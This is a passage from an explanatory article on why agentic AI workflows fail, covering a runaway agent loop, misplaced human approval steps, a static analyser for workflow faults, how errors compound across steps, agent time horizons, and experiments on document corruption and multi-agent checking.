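Chen and colleagues use one expensive runaway workflow as their main example. Reduced to its edges, their LangGraph version looks like this:

```python
graph.add_edge("research", "analyse")
graph.add_edge("analyse", "verify")
graph.add_edge("verify", "analyse")
```

The research step passes its material to the analysis step, which sends its result to the verification step. The verification step always returns the work to the analysis step. No edge leads out of this loop, so the two steps keep calling their models and the run never delivers a result. Each step works when run alone, and LangGraph compiles the graph without an error. An approval gate at the end would not have helped, because the run never reaches it.

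ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces the story to the company GetOnStack, which had four agents that researched market data and could message each other. According to Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, the analysing agent asked the verifying agent for clarification, got further instructions, expanded its work and asked for confirmation. The verifying agent then asked for more changes.

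The messages continued for 11 days because no part of the system was set up to check whether the question had been answered. Each message looked like ordinary work, and the monitoring dashboard showed nothing unusual. The team found out from the monthly bill.

Anhaia argues that any one of four missing safeguards would have exposed the loop early: a limit on model calls, a spending limit, a detector for repeated tool calls, or a trace in which a person could see the pattern. The detector looks like the weakest, because Anhaia's version compares exact inputs and would miss an agent that rephrases its question. A limit on model calls or spending works whatever the agents write.

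Both accounts give weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658, little more than half the bill. If the loop ran for the last 11 days of those four weeks, costs had already risen sevenfold before it began. The figures come from GetOnStack's account, which also advertises the company's product, as ZenML points out.

Chen and colleagues add that the bill was nearly a thousand times the $50 that a bounded run should have stayed under. But in Anhaia's article, $50 is a suggested spending cap, and nobody reports what a normal run cost.

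The three-edge version also simplifies what happened. In the published accounts, the agents kept choosing to write to each other, but in the code a fixed edge sends the work back. A program that analyzes the design can find the fixed loop with certainty. It cannot predict that two agents will keep writing to each other, but it can detect that nobody set a limit. Chen and colleagues found this kind of fault in CopilotKit, an open-source toolkit for building agents into apps, where a loop ended only if the model set a flag.

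### Approvals at the wrong moment

Faults in the approval steps are especially awkward because the workflow appears to have human review. One of the analyser's rules for visual builders looks for two human steps in a row. In slightly simplified form, it reads:

warn(h₂) ⇐ human(h₁) ∧ human(h₂) ∧ reaches(h₁, h₂) ∧ ¬routerBetween(h₁, h₂)

The rule produces a warning about a human step, h₂, if a run can reach it from another human step, h₁, without passing through a router. Suppose a clerk checks every invoice and a manager approves the large ones. If the designer forgets the router after the clerk, every invoice goes to the manager, including the small ones and the ones the clerk rejected. The manager may well assume that the clerk approved them all.

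A companion rule checks for a pause that a run can reach before any agent has done any work. With such a pause, a manager could approve "pay this invoice" before the extraction step has read the amount, and the run would contain a genuine approval from an authorised person who never saw the amount.

Two of the bug reports that Chen and colleagues cite here concern LangChain's own software. In January 2025, a user of LangGraph's JavaScript version reported that a run did not wait for an answer at its second pause. In December 2025, a user of Deep Agents, a library built on LangGraph, reported that a paused agent resumed properly if the reviewer approved its proposal, but not if the reviewer edited or rejected it. A reviewer who can only approve proposals provides no protection, and a test in which the reviewer approves everything would not reveal the problem.

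An approval can also release the wrong piece of work. In OctoBot, an open-source project, several runs shared one slot for the identifier that links a reviewer's answer to its run, so an approval could resume a run the reviewer had not examined. In an invoice workflow with the same fault, a manager's approval of a 200-euro bill could release a payment of 42,000 euros. Chen and colleagues class this as corrupted shared state, an ordinary data-handling fault that can make a correctly placed approval step ineffective.

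In OpenAIWorkshop, a public project built with Microsoft's Agent Framework, the workflow returned its final revision without passing it to the reviewer. This mistake is easy to make in any loop of drafting and reviewing. Suppose a model drafts a letter to a supplier, a reviewer asks for changes, and the model revises the letter in the last permitted round. If the loop exits right after the revision, the workflow sends the revised letter without review.

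The reviewer has seen every version except the final one, which may contain a mistake that the earlier drafts did not. The fault is the same whether the reviewer is a person or a second model. Counting the human steps wouldn't reveal it, because the review step exists and runs every time. The solution is to let the loop end only after a review and, if that review is negative, to send the letter to someone or stop the run. The project's maintainers have fixed the bug.

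### Finding the mistakes before a run

Chen and colleagues built an analyser, APSIS, that compares each workflow with 12 fault patterns and identifies the step or connection at fault. It takes a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow. They tested it on 135 faulty workflows from their collection and the repaired versions that the maintainers had accepted. A perfect tool would flag every faulty version and none of the repaired ones.

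| Method | Faulty versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code analyser | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended to read workflow graphs | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 80% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4 as judge | 88% | 67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The validators caught none of the 135 faults, partly because of how the faults were selected. When a framework won't start a faulty workflow, the developer fixes it right away and may never file a bug report. Still, a workflow can contain any of these faults and pass its framework's built-in checks.

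The model judges caught most of the faults, but they also flagged half to two thirds of the repaired workflows. They caught only 39% to 44% of the faults when they also had to identify the right category. Each judge had to check every workflow for all six categories of fault, which gave it six chances per workflow to raise a false alarm. Some of those alarms may have been correct, since a repaired workflow can contain another fault, but a developer learns little from warnings this frequent.

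On a test set in which half the workflows were faulty, 91% of APSIS's warnings were correct. This percentage, called precision, falls when faults are rarer. In a company where 100 of 1,000 workflows have such a fault, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce 84 correct warnings and 72 false ones, so only 54% would be correct. Someone could still manage to check all 156 warnings.

The 84% figure is also limited because the researchers selected bugs that leave visible signs in the design and wrote their patterns after studying reports from the same collection. These patterns would probably miss new kinds of faults.

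Merge rules and other settings matter a good deal for finding bugs. APSIS found 50% of the bugs with structural patterns alone, and patterns that also use the settings found 46 more. That 50% is higher than the share of visible bugs in the whole collection would suggest, so the test set may contain more of the easy cases.

The most convincing evidence comes from software outside the collection. Chen and colleagues ran APSIS on more than 40 active open-source projects and found 36 previously unreported bugs in 21 repositories. Maintainers have fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One of the 36 bugs was in LangChain's standard function for creating agents, where a router could return the name of a step that wasn't in its list of destinations, which crashed the run. Another project had connected two parallel branches to their common next step without making it wait for both, so the step ran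 twice.

The list includes only bugs that maintainers accepted, so it doesn't show how many false warnings the researchers discarded. Several bugs were in example workflows that frameworks supply for developers to copy. APSIS does not cover n8n, so it is unknown how many of the 167 human-gated n8n workflows put human review at the right point.

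## The arithmetic of errors across steps

A workflow with no wiring faults can still fail because a step produces a wrong output, and small error rates compound quickly over many steps. If each step of the invoice workflow were right 95% of the time, only about six invoices in ten would get through all ten steps without an error.

### Multiplying the step accuracies

Of 1,000 invoices, 950 are right after the first step. If the second step gets 95% of those right, about 902 remain, and each later step removes another twentieth of what is left. For a workflow of n steps with accuracies p₁ to pₙ, the share of runs with no error anywhere is the product:

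P(all right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

With ten independent steps, each right 95% of the time, all ten are right in 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9% of runs. The payment at step six depends only on the five steps before it. All five are right in 0.95⁵ = 77.4% of runs, so the other 22.6% carry an error into the payment.

The 95% is an assumption that keeps the sums simple, and a good model may do much better on clean invoices. Small changes in that number greatly change the results.

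| Accuracy of each step | All ten steps right | Error enters the payment | Steps at which half the runs have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 22.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 4.9% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.5% | 693 |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025): the success rate of a workflow with step accuracy p falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one point, lets the workflow run about ten times as many steps at the same success rate. The paper argues that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress in AI look slower than it is.

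A builder should use each step's own accuracy, because an average can hide a weak step. If nine steps are always right and one is right half the time, the average accuracy is 95%, but only 50% of runs succeed.

Models perform only four of the ten invoice steps, three of them before the payment. If the programs never failed and each model step was right 95% of the time, 81.5% of runs would have no errors, and 14.3% would carry an error into the payment. *Reducing Error Compounding in GenAI Systems* (Guglielmone Nemi, 2026) uses a similar four-step example to argue that developers should replace model steps with ordinary programs where they can.

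The product of the step accuracies is exact if each accuracy comes from runs in which every earlier step was right. Builders rarely have such figures. They test each step separately and assume that the results will hold once the steps are joined, but this assumption can be wrong. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, Paul and Nandy describe a system that searched a document collection and had a model answer questions from the results. After the search index was rebuilt, the search began to pass irrelevant documents to the model. The system's quality score fell from 0.82 to 0.59, while every component passed its own health checks for 11 days. Testing the model separately with good documents would not have found the problem either.

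### When some invoices are harder than others

The formula treats every invoice as equally likely to go wrong. Suppose instead that half the invoices are clean files from regular suppliers, which every step handles perfectly, and half are poor scans, which each step gets right 90% of the time. Average accuracy is still 95% per step, but all the clean invoices and 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9% of the scans get through all ten steps without error. As a result, 67.4% of all runs are fully right instead of 59.9%.

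The product underestimates the success rate of whole runs here because the errors cluster. A bad scan may cause three errors in one run, but they count as only one failed run. The same holds for any mixture of easy and hard cases, since the average of pⁿ is never smaller than the average p raised to the power n.

A mixture also makes later steps look more reliable than earlier ones when only the totals are examined, although no step has improved. After five steps, clean invoices make up 63% of the runs that are still right, and the next step is right for 96.3% of those runs.

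A company can look for such a mixture by running the same invoices twice. In this example, the two runs would be both right or both wrong for 77% of invoices, compared with 56% if every invoice had the same 67.4% chance of success.

METR, which measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, has run many of its test tasks repeatedly. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome. If the runs had been independent, the expected figure would be about 60%. Some of that agreement could come from shared conditions, such as several runs on the same faulty server, but the obvious explanation is that some tasks are harder than others.

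### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In a long conversation, the text a model works from includes its own earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues tested whether wrong answers there cause new ones. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task repeated this easy step many times and required no planning or outside knowledge.

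The researchers used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even with the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% a turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

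The growing length of the text alone could have caused the drop in accuracy, so Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models were still less accurate than at the start, but this drop was smaller in larger models and nearly vanished in those with over 200 billion parameters. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, even in those large models, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

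Self-conditioning matters when an agent processes several invoices in one conversation. It does not lower the 59.9% for the first invoice, because a run with one error already counts as wrong. Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time at each step until its first mistake, and 90% of the time from then on. The first invoice has a 59.9% chance of being fully right, the second 49.8% and the third 43.8%. The product formula, applied to each invoice separately, overestimates the chance for every invoice after the first. The drop to 90% is hypothetical, but accuracy also fell after errors in the experiment.

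Starting a new conversation for each invoice avoids the problem. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when they saw only their most recent turns, which were enough to keep a running total. Asking the models to recheck earlier work helped less. Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of space for text sooner, and some Qwen3 models made arithmetic errors during the recheck.

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. In a separate test, GPT-5 with reasoning could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. By the product formula, this accuracy corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so today's best models may well do better.

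There is little evidence on self-conditioning in newer models. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran a related test on Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model, with reasoning switched off. The model processed a list of records and wrote a running count beside each one. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one of the model's past counts by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

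This suggests keeping totals and other running values in the workflow's shared state, where a program can update them and pass the exact values to the model each time. We can infer little from it about the strongest models of late 2026.

There are signs of the same problem in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read published descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in simulated household tasks. These are judgements about why a run failed, with no control group, so the dictionary experiment is much stronger evidence that the effect exists.

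### Errors that a later step repairs

A run that has gone wrong can also come right again. If the extraction step misreads a supplier's name, the register lookup may find nothing, and an agent node could open the document again and correct the name. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) sets a simple model of such recovery against the plain product. A run is either right or wrong, and each step can move it from one state to the other. If aₜ is the share of runs that are right after t steps, p the chance that a right run stays right, and r the chance that a step repairs a wrong one, then:

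aₜ₊₁ = p × aₜ + r × (1 − aₜ)

With p at 95% and r at 20%, 81.1% of runs are right after ten steps, against 59.9% without repairs. In a longer workflow, the share would approach r / (1 − p + r), which is 80% here, instead of zero. The product formula is the special case in which r is zero.

The difference bears on a 2023 argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that models which write one word at a time are doomed on long outputs because their errors compound. If the recovery model fits the data better, the useful comparison is between systems with and without a check on their work.

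The timing of a repair also matters in the invoice workflow, because a repair at step eight may correct the archive without recovering the money. With these numbers, 15.3% of runs still reach the payment with an error.

### Half-lives and time horizons

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same arithmetic to minutes instead of steps. He used data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by METR's Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), which introduced the 50% time horizon. This is the time people typically take to complete tasks at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. A one-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, and the model itself may finish in five minutes.

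Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Success then falls like radioactivity, with the time horizon T as the half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the time a person would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. In this model, the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% success is about a seventieth of it.

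In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. These horizons are measured at 50% success, so a model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks of that length. Under the half-life model, its horizon would be 8.7 hours at 80% success. Few companies would let a workflow pay invoices with less than 99% success, and at that rate the horizon would be only about 23 minutes.

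The half-life model has not fit the evidence well, though. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Under the half-life model, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

The model also fails to match data from everyday use for longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks twice as long, the model predicts the square of that rate, or 21%, but the estimate was 35%. Researchers may give agents only the long tasks that suit an agent, and the mix of work also affects the overall rate, since success ranged from 25% for one kind of coding to 79% for monitoring training runs.

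Ord himself changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a more flexible curve with a second parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

This is the half-life model when k = 1, but with k below 1 the success rate falls faster on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord interpreted these estimates as a sign that the risk of failure declines as an agent gets further into a task.

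Zhao showed that the curve cannot support that reading, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape even if the risk within each task stays constant or rises. The mixture of clean invoices and bad scans made the later steps look better in the same way. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, these runs were evidence against a declining risk. In the newer data, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The analysis also depends on several assumptions that the data cannot verify, so the question remains open.

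For a company with short, routine tasks, the choice of curve matters more than this dispute. Suppose an invoice takes a clerk ten minutes, and a model with a 27-hour horizon handles it as well as it handles software tasks. The half-life model predicts about 4 failures in 1,000 invoices, while the curve with k = 0.6 predicts about 32. Ord notes that METR's own type of curve fits slightly better than the one with k, and that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20, so a company that needs 99% reliability has to measure it on its own invoices.

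Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Getting from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error. The rapid growth seems solid, but a single figure such as 27 hours is much less certain.

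### What checks achieve

The product formula can also show how much checks reduce the share of wrong runs, which is 40.1% without them. Suppose a check after each of the ten steps catches 80% of that step's errors and corrects them perfectly. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of runs end wrong. With a single check at the end that catches 80% of the wrong runs, 0.2 × 40.1% = 8.0% end wrong.

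| Where the checks are | Error enters the payment | Run wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| After every step | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| At the end only | 22.6% | 8.0% |
| Just before the payment only | 4.5% | 26.1% |
| Before the payment and at the end | 4.5% | 5.2% |

A single final check leaves no more runs wrong than ten checks along the way, but it happens after the payments have been made. Of 1,000 invoices, 226 would reach the bank with an error, and the check would find about 181 of them afterwards. Counting those 181 as corrected assumes that every recipient returns the money.

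The final check also causes more rework. When a check follows each step, someone repeats only the steps that failed, about 400 per 1,000 invoices. After a final check, someone must repeat everything from the first error onwards, which is about six steps per faulty invoice and 1,900 in total, not counting the work of recovering payments. However, checking every step means the company pays for 10,000 checks instead of 1,000.

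Two checks, one before the payment and one at the end, do better than ten in both columns because each covers all the work so far, while each of the ten examines only the latest step. In the table, one catch is assumed to repair the whole run, however many errors it contains. If the final check had to find each error separately, with an 80% chance for each, it would leave 9.6% of runs wrong, the same share as the ten checks.

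The least realistic assumption is that every check has the same catch rate. Comparing the extracted amount with the invoice is easy, but a reviewer at the end of the run sees records that all agree with one another and may never open the invoice. The final check would have to catch at least 76% of the wrong runs to match the ten checks, and people's catch rates vary too much to assume it will.

The probabilities of missing an error can also be multiplied only if the checks fail independently. If each of the ten checks covered all the work so far and had an independent 80% chance of finding any given error, only 1.2% of runs would end with an error. The real figure would be higher, because a second reviewer who reads the same blurred scan as the first will often miss the same digit.

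Mistakes introduced by reviewers matter more when a workflow has many checks. If each check also turns 2% of correct results into wrong ones, perhaps because a reviewer "corrects" an unusual but valid amount, the share of runs that end wrong rises from 9.6% to 25.5% with ten checks. With one final check, it rises only from 8.0% to 9.2%, because a correct invoice is reviewed once instead of ten times.

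## What experiments show about errors in long workflows

The product formula estimates how many runs contain an error, but not which step caused it or how long it went undetected. Several research teams have studied these questions by running workflows on test inputs and tracing the failures to their source.

### Where an error starts and where it surfaces

In *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran five workflows built in Dify and five in Coze, another visual builder. The workflows wrote and repaired programs, answered product questions, planned trips and researched markets. They failed on 293 of 1,387 test inputs, or 21%. The researchers added 14 failures that users had shared publicly and named the collection of 307 cases AgentFail.

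The 21% is an average across very different workflows. The program-repair workflow failed on 62 of its 100 inputs, and the code-writing workflow on 21 of 163 (13%). The researchers checked outputs against the known answer where there was one. For open tasks such as travel plans, several language models voted on whether the output met the request, so some of these failures depend on the models' judgement.

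Three annotators then looked for each failed run's root step, the earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed. Suppose the extraction step in the invoice workflow reads 4,200 as 42,000, and the purchase-order match wrongly accepts the amount. Correcting either step would prevent the wrong payment, so the root step is the extraction, which comes first. A designer should still look at the match, because it could have stopped the error.

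In 32% of the failures, the error surfaced at a different step from the one where it began. In more than 10%, the two steps were separated by over 40% of the workflow's length. In a ten-step invoice workflow, that is more than four steps, so a misread amount could be paid and recorded in the ledger before the error surfaces.

Over half the failures started in steps with a model or an agent, and about 40% of those surfaced in a different step. Among failures that started in routers and other control steps, 45% surfaced in a different step. In one case, a travel plan ignored the user's time limit. The user had to trace the problem back through seven connected steps to a planning step, whose prompt never told the model to keep such limits when it divided up the task.

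These distances count only steps within a run. A wrong payment may be discovered weeks later, when a supplier complains, and test runs cannot measure that delay.

### Causes inside and outside the model

Most AgentFail cases came from problems within a single model step, usually a gap in the model's knowledge or reasoning, or a poor prompt. Structural faults, such as a missing check on the input, were less common. Network trouble and unavailable services caused the fewest failures.

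*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) examines 1,196 failure episodes taken from bug reports on GitHub. It classifies each episode by its mechanism (65 types), the stage of the workflow, the ability involved, and who or what was responsible. About 65% of the episodes happened while a workflow was carrying out an action, such as calling a tool or running code. Of those, 61% originated outside the agent, most often in an external service or tool.

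The two collections differ partly because the researchers built them differently. Ma and colleagues mostly ran set tasks and checked the answers, which exposes weak reasoning even when no step reports an error. Li and colleagues searched GitHub, where developers write up the problems they notice, and a broken connection to an outside service is easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer. They warn against reading their percentages as the frequency of failures in deployed systems, and their searches ended in the summer of 2025.

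Knowing whether a failure began inside or outside the agent still helps with repairs. A payment call can fail in the same way whether the model supplied an invalid account number or the bank changed its interface. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failed actions and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of these 17 failures had external causes, and developers fixed all ten outside the agent. The other seven came from the agent, and developers fixed four of them in the agent itself. An engineer who rewrites the prompt after every failed call will therefore often change the wrong part of the workflow.

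People don't always agree on the cause, even when they have the evidence. Two annotators independently labelled who or what was responsible in 150 of the GitHub episodes, and their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Finding and repairing the faulty step

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the annotators' work. Given the log of a failed run and the workflow's design, the model named the right root step in 46.3% of cases. The researchers then had the system replace a suspect step's output with a corrected one and rerun the rest of the workflow. If the new run succeeded, that step was probably the source of the failure. This raised accuracy to 65.8%.

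For the invoice workflow, such re-runs need a simulated bank, since they would otherwise repeat the payment.

Naming the cause of an error was harder than finding the faulty step. The model named the right cause in 9.6% of cases when it had neither the right step nor a list of possible causes, and in 45.6% when it had both. The researchers then measured how much this information helps an automatic repair system, and how often a repair breaks inputs that had worked.

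| What the repair system knew | Failures repaired | Previously working inputs that now failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the step nor the cause | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| The step | 34.9% | 8.4% |
| The step and the cause | 66.8% | 2.8% |

The last column usually gets too little attention in debugging. If a workflow handled 790 of 1,000 invoices correctly, a repair made without knowing which step failed or why would spoil about 110 of those 790. Someone who tested only the invoice that failed would not notice.

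Largely the same team presented a tool called FlowFixer in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, July 2026). They tested it on the AgentFail cases plus 136 failures from n8n. For each step, a model writes conditions that the output should meet, such as a travel plan staying within budget. FlowFixer checks these conditions against the log of the failed run. It gives extra weight to violations in early steps, since those can affect more of what follows.

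FlowFixer found the right step in 84.4% of cases. In 87.9% of those, it also identified the right cause, so it got both right in about 74% of all cases. It repaired 71.3% of the failures, slightly more than the earlier system did when given the correct step and cause. Some of the improvement may come from a newer model. A rival method that changes and replays the agents' actions already found the right step in 79.6% of cases.

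FlowFixer also stores lessons from past repairs, and without them its repair rate fell to 48.4%. Over two thirds of the test cases came from the same ten workflows, so lessons from one failure may have helped repair later failures in the same workflow. A company with a new workflow would start without such lessons. A repair counted as successful if the changed workflow passed the original test inputs, so the repair rate doesn't measure how well repaired workflows handle new inputs.

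All of these methods start from a run that someone already knows has failed. With a silent error, somebody has to notice it first.

### Documents that a model edits again and again

Some workflows have a model update the same document, such as a price list or a supplier register, many times. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on this kind of task in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

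The test uses reversible edits, so nobody has to write a correct answer for each one. In one example, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger sorted by date. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Ten such round trips make 20 interactions.

A program for each field compares the content with the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't change the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. Every interaction is a new session without the earlier conversation, so a model's past mistakes can affect its later work only through the document. This experiment therefore measures something different from the self-conditioning tests.

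After 20 interactions, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, compared with 50% across all 19 models. Results varied greatly by field. Most models handled Python code almost without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Scores fell as documents got longer. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000 tokens. Removing irrelevant files also helped, raising GPT-5.4's final score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

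For Gemini 3.1 Pro, later round trips did less damage on average than the first. It kept 96.8% after one round trip. If each later round trip had done as much damage, the product formula would predict about 72% after ten (0.968¹⁰), but the model kept 80.9%.

| Model | Score after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Observed after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
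| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

The predicted score is too low for all five models. One likely reason is that some documents are much easier than others. If half of them lost nothing and the other half lost 6.4% per round trip, the score would still be 96.8% after one round trip, but 76% after ten. Most documents also had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some edits were repeated, and a repeated edit may do less new damage.

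GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten. A short trial is therefore a poor way to choose a model for a long series of edits. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions for some GPT models, scores kept falling, though more slowly, and GPT-5.4 ended below 60%.

The invoice workflow passes on a few fields and does not rewrite documents, so these percentages do not apply to it. They would be more relevant to the company if a model edited its supplier register every week.

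### Why a small sample can miss the damage

Most of the damage to documents came from a few large losses, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if the score drops by at least ten points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of the runs had at least one critical failure within 20 interactions, and these failures accounted for 86% of its total loss.

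By a rough calculation, critical failures took away about 43 points on average from the runs that had them. Small losses averaged less than three points across all runs. A person who receives one of the good documents has little reason to suspect that others were badly damaged.

A reviewer who checks only a small sample can easily miss critical failures. A Gemini document that had not yet had a critical failure had roughly a 5% chance of one in each round trip. A reviewer who checks ten randomly chosen round trips would therefore see no critical failure about 60% of the time and might conclude that the model rarely makes mistakes.

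Checking finished documents works better, because each one contains the damage from every earlier edit. With 38% of documents affected, a random sample of five would miss the problem only about 9% of the time. The reviewer still needs something reliable to compare each document with. In the experiment this was the original, since the final version should have been identical to it. Real edits are supposed to change the document, so the reviewer has to know which changes are right.

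A program could catch some large losses by counting the entries in a ledger before and after an edit. This check would work best with weaker models, whose errors were mostly deletions. The strongest models mostly corrupted content without deleting it, so the counts could still match.

### Tools and verification loops

Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, so that a model wouldn't have to retype a whole ledger to change a few lines. All four did worse with the tools, by about six points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

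The models processed two to five times as much text when they used tools, and they often wrote files out directly when they could have run code. The two models that used code most often, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, lost about three points each, while the other two lost eight or nine. The test left out the jobs that tools would probably have helped with most, those that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet.

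After the paper drew attention, its researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps and a simpler tool setup than a production system would have. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, which matches the results for the five best models in the paper.

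The clarification adds that production systems can reduce the damage with tools made for a particular field and with verification loops, in which the system checks an edit and repeats it if necessary. A check after each edit could plausibly stop a large loss before the next edit builds on it, but the clarification includes no measurements of these loops. A buyer would need to ask a supplier what the loop compares and how many errors it catches.

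The 25% loss is probably too high an estimate for today's best models. On DELEGATE-52, GPT-4o scored 14.7% and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Stronger models have come out since, though they seem to have no published scores yet.

### When a coordinator checks the work

When several agents share a task, errors can pass between them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team on six sets of tasks. The experiments used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every arrangement had a similar computing budget.

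In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In another, a coordinator model assigned the work and checked the answers before combining them. The researchers report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for the separate agents and 4.4 for the coordinated team, with a single agent set at 1.

The 17-fold figure is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong results, and the success rates differ much less.

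| Arrangement | Average success | Average failure |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 53.4% |
| Separate agents, no checking | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| Agents with a coordinator | 46.3% | 53.7% |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 52.3% |

The separate agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. Adding a coordinator brought the team's failure rate back to that of a single agent, but the team took almost four times as many turns. The coordinator also divided up the work and passed on information, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from checking. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other differences between the teams, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

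The type of task mattered more. In financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at the same time, success rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a coordinated team. Even the separate agents had a success rate more than 50% higher than the single agent's. In a Minecraft planning task, where each action depended on the one before, success fell from 56.8% with one agent to 28.2% with a coordinator.

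Paying an invoice is closer to the planning task, because the payment depends on the match and the match depends on the extracted fields. Splitting it among agents seems unlikely to help. The experiment did not test the much simpler change of adding one check just before the payment.

### Rejected work that other agents copy

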